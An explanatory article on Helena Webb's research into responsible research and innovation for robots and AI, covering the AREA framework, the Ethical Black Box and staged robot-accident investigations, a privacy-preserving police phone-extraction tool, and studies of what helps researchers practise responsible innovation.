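# Helena Webb on responsible research and innovation for autonomous systems and AI

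## What is responsible research and innovation, and how did Helena Webb come to work on it?

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach in which researchers consider the social, ethical and environmental effects of their work as they do it, together with the people it may affect. Many authors call it responsible innovation. Helena Webb, a socio-technical researcher at the University of Nottingham, studies how computer scientists can put RRI into practice. "Socio-technical" here means that she studies a technology and the people around it together. She has done nearly all of this work jointly, much of it with Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, and some with Bernd Stahl at Nottingham.

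### Four dimensions and the AREA framework

Webb and her colleagues usually start from the account of RRI in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), who developed it partly through a publicly funded British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The account has four dimensions. Anticipation means asking what a line of research could lead to, including unintended results. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own motives and assumptions and admit what they do not know. Inclusion means bringing other people into the discussion, including members of the public who might otherwise hear of the work only once it was finished. Responsiveness is the capacity to change the direction of the research because of what the other three reveal.

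The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds much of the UK's academic computing research, turned these dimensions into instructions. Its AREA framework asks researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act, which correspond respectively to anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. EPSRC thanks Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe for their help in producing the framework, which explains the match.

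Under "anticipate", EPSRC tells researchers to explore possible impacts that might otherwise go undiscussed, rather than to predict. "Act" means using the other activities to influence the direction of the research. A team that ran thoughtful workshops but then built exactly what it had planned, whatever people said, would not be doing this.

For example, a team might be designing a robot for care homes that reminds residents to take their medicine and alerts staff when somebody falls. The team anticipates by listing what might happen if the robot fails and if it works. The robot might miss a fall, or it might be so reliable that a manager cuts the night shift. Residents might also stop walking about for fear of setting off an alarm. The team reflects by asking why it is building a robot at all, who decided that too few alerts was the problem, and whether it has assumed that residents would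 prefer a machine to a visit from staff.

The care-robot team engages by putting these questions to residents, relatives and care workers while the design can still change. In a 2023 paper listed in University of Nottingham's *Dr HELENA WEBB's Outputs*, for example, Piskopani, Webb and Caleb-Solly used a Knowledge Café, a format built on informal group conversation, to raise public awareness of data protection issues in health and social care robots. Raising awareness is only part of engaging under AREA, because what people say should also reach the designers. To act, the care-robot team might replace a camera with a pressure sensor in the floor, make it a condition of the trial that night staffing stays the same, or drop the project.

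EPSRC says that it does not wish to be prescriptive and that detailed consideration may sometimes be "premature or even unwarranted". It expects researchers to reflect on their motivations, talk with the public where appropriate, and tell both EPSRC and their own institution about any concerns that come up. The framework includes no penalty for ignoring these expectations.

### What RRI adds to research ethics review

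Most universities already require ethics review, in which a committee checks a study before it begins. The committee mainly protects the people taking part. In the care-home trial, it would check whether residents, including those with dementia, had given informed consent and whether the team would store the video safely. It would not normally consider effects beyond the study, such as what happens to night staffing across the country if the robot sells well. And if the team tested its fall-detection software only on simulated data, there might be no participants to protect and little for a committee to review, even though the software could later affect thousands of people.

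Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues started from this gap in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), writing of a growing recognition that ethics review in computing may not deal with the wider consequences of innovation for society. In their account, RRI keeps ethics review, links it with other existing practices, such as professional codes and participatory design (in which future users help to design a system), and gives them all a wider reach. In *Responsible innovation*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body to which EPSRC belongs, similarly describes responsible innovation as going beyond ethics, public engagement, risk and regulation.

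### Why computing might need its own version

RRI developed around nanotechnology and then spread to fields such as synthetic biology and geoengineering. In an article based on interviews, Jirotka and colleagues argued that it would need to be adapted for computing. They interviewed UK computer scientists, from PhD students to leading figures, as well as EPSRC portfolio managers and representatives of professional bodies. Webb is not an author of the article, but much of her later work addresses the problem it describes.

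The article groups the interviewees' worries under four Ps: product, process, people and purpose. The worry about product is that computing researchers often cannot predict how people will use their results, because the risks of fundamental work show up only in use, and because companies and users apply applied work in ways its designers never imagined. The worry about process is speed, since somebody can release software and see it spread widely on the same day, with little or no oversight. The worry about people is what the ethicist Deborah Johnson calls "the problem of many hands". So many individuals contribute to a system, especially an open-source one, that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the outcome. The worry about purpose is that as technologies merge, it becomes difficult to say where one system ends and the next begins, and so what a given piece of research is for.

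The interviews show that people in computing believe their field is different, but don't compare it with other fields. Drugs and aircraft also involve many people, for example. Jirotka and colleagues accordingly write only that the challenges "may go beyond" those elsewhere. The argument from speed seems the most convincing, because a year-long public consultation suits a technology that takes ten years to reach the market but is of little help with software due for release next week.

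Some interviewees went further and concluded that trying to foresee the effects of computing research is inappropriate because society, not the science, determines how people use it. Jirotka and colleagues took this scepticism seriously but did not accept that it rules out anticipation. They replied that computer scientists have been producing visions of the future for decades, often without noticing, and that those visions have shaped what got built and closed off alternatives. On this view, anticipation makes explicit what researchers already do.

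Their own proposal, AREA Plus, combines the four AREA activities with the four Ps. A researcher picks a cell in a grid and finds further questions and reading there. The framework does not determine which research is responsible, and its designers thought no framework could. They pointed out that people in a democracy disagree about what is desirable, and that somebody can misuse stakeholder engagement for their own ends. RRI also has values of its own. AREA Plus offers a process for noticing issues and responding to other people's needs, so two teams could both follow it in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same robot.

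### How far funders still back it

Researchers tend to do what funders ask for, so it matters whether funders ask for RRI. The European Union pushed for RRI for a few years and then largely stopped. *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation* (Griessler, Braun and colleagues, 2023) traces this change through the EU's multi-year research programmes. The budget line for science and society grew from €88 million in the programme that began in 2002 to €462 million in Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020 and treated RRI as a theme for every field. Its successor, Horizon Europe, has no separate programme for RRI and no policy unit to run one, and RRI appears only marginally in its legal texts.

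The European Commission had also used the term rather differently, dividing RRI into five "keys": gender equality, public engagement, science education, open access and ethics governance. A project team could make progress on several of these without considering whether its technology was a good idea. Griessler and colleagues see the shifting definition as one of the weaknesses that made RRI vulnerable when a new research commissioner introduced the rival slogan of open science and open innovation in 2015. They took part in many EU-funded RRI projects, which gives them inside knowledge and also a stake in the outcome, but the budget figures and legal texts confirm that RRI declined.

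The Commission's July 2025 proposal for the next EU research programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034, centres on economic competitiveness. REINFORCING's *Embedding Openness and Responsibility in the Next Framework Programme* (2025), a policy brief from a project that promotes RRI, welcomed the proposal's attention to societal challenges but found it "rather silent" on opening research to citizens and civil society. The proposal could still change, as negotiators don't expect to finish until 2027. The Commission also left RRI out of its first proposal for Horizon 2020, and the European Parliament had it added. But when supporters petitioned for RRI's inclusion in Horizon Europe, they got almost nothing.

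UK funders have continued to support responsible innovation. In *Implementing responsible innovation* (2024), Stahl, Portillo and colleagues, including Webb, judged that this support still seemed strong, though uneven between research councils. Both main policy pages remain in force. EPSRC last updated the AREA framework in January 2026, and UKRI updated its page on responsible innovation, which points researchers to AREA, in July 2026. University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* mentions mandatory training for PhD students in EPSRC's doctoral training centres. According to Imperial College London's *Responsible Research Innovation*, applicants for one type of UKRI funding, meant to help research have an impact, must now consider responsible innovation in their projects.

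The emphasis has shifted a little for AI. UKRI published its first dedicated AI strategy in February 2026 (OECD, *UKRI AI Strategy*, 2026). One of its six priority areas is responsible and trustworthy AI, under which UKRI promises appropriate tools and training to help the projects it funds develop AI responsibly, "mandated where appropriate". This could turn out firmer than anything in AREA, depending on what UKRI decides is appropriate. But the strategy uses the phrase "responsible AI" where older documents would have used RRI, and repeatedly pairs it with adoption and growth. Under AREA, researchers are asked to question the purpose of their work, and it is harder to see where that question fits when UKRI has already chosen widespread adoption as the goal.

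### Webb's path into the field

Webb came to computing from social science. She studied social and political sciences at Cambridge, followed by a master's degree in research methods and a PhD at Nottingham. Her PhD was about communication between doctors and patients in specialist obesity clinics, according to the University of Oxford's *Helena Webb*. From 2009 to 2014 she worked at King's College London, in a research centre known for filming people at work and studying closely how they use tools and technologies with one another. Her projects there covered eye care, electronic health records and robotic surgery. In November 2014 she joined the Human Centred Computing group in Oxford's computer science department. She worked first on the spread of harmful content on social media, then on how users experience platforms run by algorithms, and later on RoboTIPS, Jirotka's project on responsible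 robots. She also served on the department's research ethics committee and helped set up its undergraduate course on ethics and responsible innovation. Her early training probably explains why her research often begins with what people say and do in a particular situation, while other writers on the ethics of technology begin with principles.

She moved to Nottingham in August 2021 and is now an assistant professor there. She belongs to Responsible Digital Futures, a group that combines research on acceptable and sustainable digital technology with practical guidance, and she teaches RRI to doctoral students. The University of Nottingham's *Helena Webb* lists two projects that were due to end in winter 2025, one on safe research into online communities and one on the internet and wellbeing at work. A third, ArcAIArt, runs until spring 2028 and is about the responsible use of AI in making,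 archiving and preserving art. A fourth, on using AI to improve decisions about offers of donor kidneys, was due to begin in autumn 2025.

Two national programmes recur in her work. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) coordinates UKRI's research programme on autonomous systems, such as robots and driverless vehicles, that people have good reason to trust. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a network that carries out and funds research on responsible AI. UKRI has put £31 million into the network's five-year programme, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. The University of Southampton leads the network, and Nottingham is a partner. The two programmes overlap. Webb worked on a partnership between the TAS Hub and Good Systems, a programme at the University of Texas at Austin, and RAi UK counts that partnership among its own international projects.

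Webb writes about AI harms that are already happening or close at hand. A 2024 conference paper on policing, with Webb as first author, lists data bias, data protection, accuracy and privacy as the risks of AI-driven tools. Her Oxford profile discusses the safety of social robots, which interact with people and decide for themselves what to do. It says that when something seems to go wrong, people need to be able to recover what the robot did and why. Neither of her university profiles mentions catastrophic risk from AI, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

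## How can people help investigate technologies that might harm them?

Webb's most developed answer comes from RoboTIPS, Jirotka's robotics project, which ran from March 2019 to February 2024. EPSRC funded it as a fellowship, with Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab as co-investigator. The project assumed that social robots will sometimes hurt people and that somebody will need to find out why. Members of the public matter as witnesses because often nobody else will have been near the robot.

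*Robot Accident Investigation* by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), which Webb co-wrote, gives reasons to expect accidents with social robots. Industrial robots mostly work inside safety cages, and their operators are trained. A care robot works in a cluttered flat, beside someone who may have had no more training than they would for a vacuum cleaner. It can also do harm without touching anyone, for instance if a resident comes to believe that it cares about her. This was a forecast, because there was almost no data on accidents with social robots. The team knew about one accident, in which a shopping-centre security robot bruised a child's leg, only because the national press reported it. There was also no framework for investigating such accidents, so a family wanting answers would have depended on the manufacturer's goodwill.

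### The Ethical Black Box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot carry an Ethical Black Box (EBB), a data recorder modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. It keeps a time-stamped log of what the robot senses, the commands it sends to its motors, and its internal state. On Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the log would include compressed camera images, sound, joint positions, anything the robot said, the battery level and whether the WiFi was working. It should also cover the higher-level decisions of the robot's AI. Storage is limited, so new entries overwrite old ones. Storing images and sound from somebody's home creates a privacy risk, which designers would have to weigh against what an investigator might need.

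UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* describes the proposal as calling for a legal requirement. So far, only a draft open standard exists, which Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published, without Webb, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Winfield (2022) invited comments on it in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, explaining that it covers only which data to save and in what format.

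The log is only one source of evidence. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues work through an imaginary case that the project went on to use repeatedly. Rose, an elderly woman in a retirement complex, falls in her kitchen. A neighbour finds her on the floor some time later, and her care robot, which should have raised the alarm, is wandering about. Investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager, and get a report from Rose's doctor. The EBB shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking the sensors in Rose's home, that its own sensors were producing bad data, and that it had been asking aloud for help with the connection. The cleaner mentions that she wipes the robot down with disinfectant every week, as the complex requires. Her account suggests a possible cause of the sensor faults, which the log did not reveal.

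The investigators then link the facts using "why-because analysis". For each pair of events, they ask whether the second would still have happened without the first, and draw an arrow only if it would not. They identify two accidents: Rose fell when she climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard, which the robot did not cause, and the robot then failed to raise the alarm. They recommend changes including a backup connection over the mobile phone network and sending faults to an engineer, since Rose had probably not understood the robot's requests. Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the evidence, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

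*Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, an earlier paper with Webb as first author, explains why the recorder is not enough on its own. It draws on Lucy Suchman, who argued that people use plans as a resource when they act and do not simply carry them out. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues apply this to safety guidelines. They argue that a guideline doesn't make an encounter safe, because safety depends on what a particular person and a particular robot do in a particular place. They expect even two runs of an identical scenario to produce different logs. They also don't treat the robot's record as neutral. People have to interpret it alongside other testimony, and in the researchers' view this social process, which includes the recorder, is what improves safety.

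Another of the project's aims fits less well with RRI. The RoboTIPS researchers hoped that investigations would stop any single accident from jeopardising public acceptance of social robots, much as air accident investigations reassure passengers. This assumes that people should accept the robots. None of the six recommendations in the Rose case addresses whether the complex should be using them at all, a question the designers would face under the AREA framework.

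### The Virtual Witness Testimony interview

To design a good investigation, the team needed to know what witnesses do at the scene and what they remember. It planned to stage accidents with real robots, but this would take at least a full day of each participant's time. Nobody knew, either, how upsetting it might be to find a person apparently hurt by a robot. Then the Covid lockdown closed the laboratory. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's alternative, the Virtual Witness Testimony interview, in which a participant on a video call plays Rose's neighbour.

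The researcher narrates the interview like a game master in a tabletop role-playing game, and an expert game master advised the team on how to do this. The interview begins with a few background questions, including whether the participant would have a robot at home. The narrator then tells the participant that the year is 2025 and that they are 70, recently retired and a little forgetful, with sore knees. One drawing shows the communal area of the complex, and another shows Rose, who has just won a prize at bingo.

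Next the participant sees their own flat and robot. They name the robot, work out what the icons on its body mean, and practise by asking it the time, and the researcher gives the robot's reply. The team placed the icon for fall detection among seven others so that participants would learn about it without guessing that it mattered.

The participant then walks over to Rose's flat to collect her for bingo and knocks, but no one answers. They might open the door, fetch a member of staff or call for help, and the narrator responds to each choice using a decision tree the team had prepared. Once inside, they see a drawing that shows Rose on the floor with her robot nearby. Whatever they say to the robot, it answers only "Can you help? Cannot connect to Internet." If they ignore it, the narrator has it move closer and say the same thing. In most versions an ambulance eventually takes Rose to hospital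 with a broken hip.

The screen goes white, and the story jumps to the next day, though only moments have passed in reality. The manager of the complex wants to know everything the neighbour did and saw, what might have happened to Rose, and whether anything was odd about the robot. The researcher can now compare the testimony with the recording of what the participant said and heard.

The team chose drawings partly because animation would have taken too long to make and robot simulation software could not show enough of the setting. Drawings also reduced the risk of distress, and the team asked the illustrators for pictures that nobody could mistake for photographs and to show Rose without visible injuries. Working online made the interviews quick to arrange and easy to change if a scenario failed, and it kept participants away from any real robot.

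Webb and colleagues present all this as applying RRI to their own research, because they thought a study of responsible robots should itself be done responsibly. The hardest decision was how much to tell people beforehand. Participants needed to know enough to give informed consent, but too much detail would have spoiled their spontaneous reactions. The team compromised by saying that the interview involved robots that "might go wrong" and keeping the story secret. It also let people take part with their cameras off, stored recordings on a local drive, and avoided Zoom's automatic transcription in case the recordings became training data. An ethics committee would want many of these precautions anyway. The study went further by asking people with no background in robotics or medicine to help shape a safety procedure that did not yet exist, though they did so by reacting to a story and were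 not asked what a recorder should store.

### What the first interviews found

The first trial took place in November 2020. Twenty-five people signed up within four days, and 22 took part. One researcher interviewed them within ten days and recorded about 12 hours of video. Everyone completed the role-play, and everyone who entered Rose's flat tried to get her medical help. All but three mentioned the robot unprompted when describing the scene. Most tried to use it, usually to make an emergency call, and seven went back to their own flat to use their own robot. Seven tried to work out why Rose's robot was offline or to reconnect it, while six said they would not try.

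The most useful result for accident investigation is that several participants left out of their testimony that the robot had spoken to them or come closer only minutes before. They did not recall it even when the researcher asked about the robot. Webb and colleagues give no exact number and do not claim to know the cause, since people may have forgotten these details or thought them too ordinary to mention. Either way, this is a good argument for the EBB, because the robot's words were the main clue to what had gone wrong. The team could spot the omission only because it had a recording of the interview, and after a real accident there would be no such recording without something like the EBB.

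No participant showed signs of distress, which the team defined as becoming highly emotional or unable to respond. This is reassuring about the online format, but it is weaker evidence that a staged accident with a real robot would not cause distress, because many participants may not have been very absorbed. They were at home or at work, with phones and other people around them. One participant, on finding Rose, joked that they would look for someone else to go to bingo with. The detachment that protected people probably also made their reactions less realistic, a trade-off that Webb and colleagues accept.

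Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only two said they would check whether Rose's door was unlocked, whereas several went home to fetch a robot first. They knew the study was about robots, and the recruitment notice had told them that robots might go wrong, so they had a reason to suspect the machine, which a real neighbour might not have had.

The drawings were another limitation. In the original scenario, Rose has bruises on her legs and the robot is moving back and forth beside her, which suggests that it hit her. Still pictures could not convey this, and the team largely dropped it. Only two people raised the possibility of a collision, but this reflects what they were shown and isn't evidence that witnesses overlook collisions.

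The trial had only 22 participants. Sixteen were under 36, and all had a degree or were studying for one. They imagined life as a 70-year-old in supported housing, but people who actually live there might notice different things or trust the robot more. The team that invented the method also ran the trial and judged it a success. They didn't compare the method with any other, so the trial shows that the interview is workable and needs few resources, but not whether it gives better evidence than an ordinary interview about an imagined accident.

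### From drawings to staged accidents

The team staged Rose's accident with a real Pepper robot in Bristol in April 2022. All five volunteers were men, so the character was renamed Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the full scenario, and two Oxford colleagues who knew none of it acted as investigators. Winfield reported that they correctly worked out the robot's role from the log and from testimony that was "not always reliable". The team ran a full version in July with two new investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety. According to Responsible Digital Futures, they also reached the correct conclusion.

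The next case, in Oxford in June 2023, involved a girl who had become unhealthily attached to a toy robot dog. A software virus then made the dog behave differently. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged the investigation but not the harm to the child. The investigators again found the cause. The project thanked Helena Webb, among others, for taking part.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. It describes an accident staged in February 2024 with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer lift things. The Webb named here is Nicola Webb of the Bristol lab; Helena Webb is not an author. In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes on lifting boxes alone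 until one drops on his face. Paul says the suit stopped responding. His manager thinks he was too upset to control it properly.

The investigators used the log to settle that disagreement. All its readings had gone to zero at the time of the accident, so they concluded that the suit had lost power, as the organisers had arranged. Without the log, they might well have blamed Paul, who had broken the rules. They could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but they had little confidence in this because a fault that day had stopped it recording the sensors that pick up muscle signals.

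Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power cut. Later in the same paper, they recommend that the EBB record a regular "heartbeat" confirming that the robot is on, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The second passage is more convincing. The investigators were right about the power, but a broken EBB could have produced the same zeros while the suit was working perfectly.

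The investigators also struggled to read the data and asked for a tool that would plot or replay it. Afterwards, they thought they should have studied the log before interviewing anyone, so that they could ask better questions. But they also saw a danger in starting with the log. Because it is persuasive but incomplete, an investigator who reads it first may stop listening to someone like the cleaner in the Rose case.

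These exercises show that investigators can combine logs and testimony to find the planned cause of a staged accident. They are weaker evidence of how much the EBB adds, because the exoskeleton trial had no second team working without it. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, was also not an outsider, since he had co-written the 2020 framework that the exercises were meant to test.

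### Care-robot data and police phone searches

Webb has also worked on other ways of involving people before anything goes wrong. In June 2022 Sayers (2022) announced a Knowledge Café at Nottingham, open to anyone who registered. Visitors would see assistive robots working and then discuss their benefits and risks, how the robots use their data, and how far data protection law and ethics reduce the risks. Anna-Maria Piskopani, a researcher in IT law, and Praminda Caleb-Solly, a professor of embodied intelligence, organised the event. Webb co-wrote the resulting paper with them, *Using a Knowledge Café approach as a public engagement activity*, which connects public reluctance to accept health robots with the intensive collection of personal data the robots need.

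TrustScapes is a 2023 project led by Ito-Jaeger, with Webb as a co-author. The University of Nottingham describes it as an open-access tool that helps people visualise their concerns about data protection, algorithmic bias and online safety, and the policies they would recommend.

The policing work produced software. British police investigating a crime may ask or compel a suspect, witness or complainant to hand over a phone, and until recently they copied everything on it by default. *Responsible AI in Policing* (Webb, Fitzroy-Dale and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source alternative, RIME, which extracts only part of the data, such as messages with certain contacts between certain dates. The College of Policing's *Trustworthy and useful tools for mobile phone extraction* lists Webb first among the project's four principal researchers.

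RIME can replace names and numbers with consistent pseudonyms, which investigators remove only if a person becomes relevant to the case. The developers tried using large language models to find the names, but an older technique did better than any model small enough to run locally. This 2024 result may not hold for newer models. The developers had more trouble with a feature that sorts messages by whether they might be evidence. People rarely mention crimes outright, and their slang varies by region, so a classifier trained on one region's slang could be unfair to people from another.

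The project's stakeholders commonly asked for smaller, more readable reports, because police staff were opening enormous files on old, slow computers. They also explained that even when the police want only part of a phone's data, the defence or the Crown Prosecution Service may ask for all of it. A privacy-preserving tool cannot protect phone owners if a prosecutor can insist on all their data. Webb and colleagues do not say how many people they spoke to, and they cite campaign groups and the data protection regulator for the fears of phone owners. They also do not report any change in police policy. The limits on what RIME extracts follow new official guidance, and they describe the request for better reports as something to balance against exploring the latest AI techniques. They conclude that being responsible includes not overstating what AI can do for the police, which fits what they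 heard from stakeholders.

### A challenge from the arts

All these projects assume that a good autonomous system is safe, reliable and explainable. In *Five Provocations for a More Creative TAS*, Benford, Hazzard and colleagues (2023) ask whether this must always be true. Webb is the fourth of the paper's eight authors. Steve Benford, the lead author, had earlier studied deliberately uncomfortable experiences, including a game in which some players agreed to be kidnapped. Webb's team had drawn on that research to design the witness interview.

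The paper proposes that designers look beyond failure to improvisation, beyond control to surrender, beyond explanation to interpretation, beyond caution to playfulness, and beyond tools to co-creators. Its evidence comes from artworks. In *Climb!*, a pianist plays a duet with a self-playing piano, and wrong notes can change the route the music takes, so a flawless performance would be dull. *The Broncomatic* is a robotic rodeo bull that twists more as its rider breathes more. Riders try to hold their breath, knowing they can't for long, and enjoy the moment they lose control. A system in an Oslo museum guesses visitors' emotions from their faces but gives no explanation, so visitors have to decide what to make of its guesses.

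Benford and colleagues invite readers to apply these ideas outside art, and some of them do apply there. They mention a self-parking car that squeezed into a tight space but took so long that traffic queued behind it, a failure that a purely technical test would have missed. The case for surrendering control is harder to extend to care. The bull's riders chose to get on, landed on an inflatable floor, and had an operator watching who could shut the machine down. Rose depended on her robot to call for help, and she was alone with it when it failed.

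## What helps or stops researchers putting responsible innovation into practice?

RoboTIPS had five years and its own grant to work out how witnesses could help investigate robot accidents. A computing researcher on a one-year contract has to fit RRI around another job, and may have no training in it. Bernd Stahl led a 2024 study of what helps such researchers practise RRI and what stops them. Webb is one of the study's twelve authors. Most of them are listed alphabetically, so her place at the end doesn't show how much she contributed.

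### Fourteen interviews and two volunteer projects

The team interviewed 14 people online between July and September 2021. They came from two linked research programmes, one on trustworthy autonomous systems and the other on the ethical use of personal data. Eight were research fellows and three were senior academics. The others were a PhD student, a research facilitator and a researcher at a partner organisation. Twelve of the 14 were working on projects that lasted only 12 months.

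Alongside the interviews, the team worked with two 12-month computing projects that had volunteered. The researchers on each project filled in the ORBIT self-assessment, an online questionnaire about RRI, in their own time. Each project team then held an online workshop using the Moral-IT cards, a deck that prompts people to discuss the ethics of a technology they are developing. Peter Craigon, a co-author of the study, had co-designed the deck. Stahl and colleagues turned the results into questions for the project leaders, hoping these would lead to a joint action plan.

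The first project was developing a new way to record how flexible shoppers are in their preferences, so that manufacturers could design products that suit many people at once. Its researchers found the exercises very time-consuming, but looking back, they thought the time was well spent, because the exercises made them think hard about the benefits and harms of their method and helped them complete their application for ethics approval. But the two studies ran in parallel, which left little time to write and carry out an action plan. Many of the questions ended up being about a possible follow-on project.

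The second project worked with a company that offers counselling and used AI to help moderate online forums. The software sorted posts, especially those by young people, by whether they showed signs of problems such as bullying, self-harm or drug abuse. The team faced questions about consent, including what to do about anonymous posts by children under 13, whose data required parental consent. The researchers and their partners decided to stop using data from under-13s. They also planned to discuss which parts of the software to release openly and which to keep closed because of the risk of misuse.

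The under-13 decision is the study's clearest case of RRI changing what researchers did. Oddly, Stahl and colleagues write that their work had "little immediate impact" on the research in the projects, though they may have been thinking of the action plans. The decision is also weaker evidence for RRI than it first appears, because ethics committees look specifically at consent, and one might well have asked for the same change.

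### What the researchers found difficult

Stahl and colleagues sorted their findings from the interviews and the two projects into three levels. The middle level, called the meso-level, lies between a single project and a whole university or funder.

| Level | What helps | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or project | Seeing the benefits, such as better results or less harm; working closely with stakeholders | Too little time; not knowing what the university requires |
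| Programme (meso-level) | A shared idea of what RRI means in the field; colleagues who know the tools; help with applying general policies | Universities and companies working to different timetables and expectations |
| University, funder or national policy | Clear policies; funders that require RRI | Unclear responsibility for RRI; unclear expectations |

Lack of time was the main complaint. One interviewee said that researchers get time to fill in ethics forms because the forms are compulsory, whereas thinking about outcomes is "something you should do" but earns no credit. Another had once written the RRI part of a funding bid with no training and only the AREA web pages for guidance, and said, "I had to guess what it was". Webb also co-wrote *Assessing responsible innovation training* (2023).

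The interviewees had practical suggestions, including a prize for responsible innovation and a colleague who would spend a quarter of their working time running RRI sessions. As an example of RRI making a difference, one said that a panel of patients and members of the public had changed the direction of the project. But all the interviewees thought RRI would be hard to evaluate, and most opposed letting evaluation become box-ticking. This is hard to reconcile with their wish for more recognition, since a university can't reward good RRI unless somebody judges its quality.

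### The argument for the meso-level

Stahl and colleagues argue that the success of RRI depends significantly on research programmes and similar groups. A university's policy has to cover every subject, so it tends to be vague. A project team knows its own subject but may break up after a year. A programme can work out what RRI means for, say, language-processing software, and keep people who know how to run a workshop. It can also maintain relationships with companies and patient groups from one project to the next.

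A programme can also pay for work before a project officially begins. In their editorial for a special issue, Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*, describe a contribution by Stevienna de Saille's team that explains why this is useful. Stakeholders should help to define the problem, but researchers usually have no money to involve them until they have won a grant, and by then they have already defined it. (Webb was not one of the issue's editors.)

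The argument is plausible, but the study is a weak test of it. Both projects had volunteered, and both belonged to programmes that already required applicants to write about RRI. The study did not compare them with a project outside such a programme. Seven of the 14 interviewees came from the two projects, and several of the researchers studied co-wrote the paper. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that they were part of the research environment they were trying to change.

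They also acknowledge that the barriers could be classified differently. They put lack of time at the project level, but the programmes presumably chose to fund 12-month projects. If so, the meso-level helped cause the shortage of time it is supposed to relieve, and longer grants might do as much good as more support. Programmes are also temporary. Stahl and colleagues give the example of a type of UK grant that runs for at most six years, after which the experienced staff may leave.

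In *Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application*, which Webb co-wrote, Zhao, Patel and colleagues (2023) describe a longer project in which their interdisciplinary team was able to hold monthly workshops based on AREA between 2019 and 2021 and analyse its records of the discussions. Stahl and colleagues had planned two workshops with each of their projects but cut this to one for lack of time.

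The most convincing finding by Stahl and colleagues is that tools such as the Moral-IT cards can start a discussion, but a team needs somebody with the expertise to guide it. The programme is an obvious place to find such a person, so a project that already has its own specialist needs the programme less.

### RRI as a source of research questions

Chen, Nichele and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible research and innovation in practice*, describe a project that did have its own specialist. It was almost certainly the consumer-data project in Stahl and colleagues' study, though neither paper says so. Both projects are about flexible consumer preferences, and Elena Nichele and Christian Wagner co-wrote both papers. The proposal that Chen and colleagues quote also shares wording with Stahl and colleagues' paper, including the hope of "re-enfranchising consumers in the design process".

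Chen and colleagues argue that researchers often treat RRI as a "speed bump", a set of limits on how they may carry out a study, when it can also suggest what to study. In their project, people answered survey questions by circling a range on a scale, and a wide range meant they were flexible. Before settling their research questions, the researchers discussed who might lose out if companies adopted the method, and identified a risk they called "tolerance penalisation". If women tended to circle wider ranges than men, for example, a company looking for a product acceptable to everyone could move it towards what men want, because women would appear not to mind. Nobody knew whether this would happen, so the team made differences between groups part of the research and announced in advance that it would look for them.

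RRI also changed how the team treated participants. The team let people from industry remove anything they liked from the transcripts of their discussions, even though it risked losing valuable data. This went further than the team had promised in its ethics application, so here RRI did add something to ethics review. But the ethics sessions took up a substantial amount of the whole team's time, and recruiting a sample that matched the UK population cost a lot of money. Chen and colleagues suspect that the safeguards made people from industry speak more openly, but accept that this is hard to verify.

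They say that the early discussions happened largely because the funder asked applicants to write about RRI. If this was the consumer-data project, the funder was the research programme, and one of its rules had helped to change a research question. That is better evidence for the meso-level argument than anything that came out of the workshops. But the project also had a separate strand of work on ethical and social questions, led by a researcher with a background in RRI. The rule might have achieved much less in a team of engineers without such a researcher.

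### The Prompts and Practice cards

Some of the same researchers later designed a tool for people with little time. In *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards*, Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2023) explain that existing card decks could take one or two hours to use, and they wanted one that would take 20 to 60 minutes. They started from the AREA Plus grid of four activities and four Ps. Each card has a few questions on the top half and suggested actions below. Webb did not write this paper, but the University of Nottingham's *Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards* lists her among the nine people involved in making the deck.

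The first public version, released in August 2022, covered 18 aspects of RRI because the designers gave two cells of the grid an extra card. The 2023 version has one card for each of the 16 cells, plus an introductory card for each of the four activities. In one exercise, a team sorts the 16 cards under headings such as "Quick wins" and then agrees what to do first.

The forum project can illustrate how a card works, although the answers here are invented rather than taken from its researchers. The "Unintended Consequences" card, published by the University of Nottingham with the rest of the deck, has three questions. The first is how people could use or misuse the work. A school or police force might want software that picks out teenagers who write about drugs. The second is what negative consequences the work might have. Young people who realised that a machine was reading their posts might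 switch to slang the software couldn't detect, or stop writing about self-harm altogether.

The card's last question is what might happen if the work goes wrong. The software might miss a post from somebody in danger while the moderators were relying on it. Posts by under-13s were left out of the training data to solve the problem of consent, so the software may be worse at interpreting their posts. These children could be less well protected if the company later used the software on everyone's posts. The team might respond by testing the software separately for that age group, or by telling the company not to use it there.

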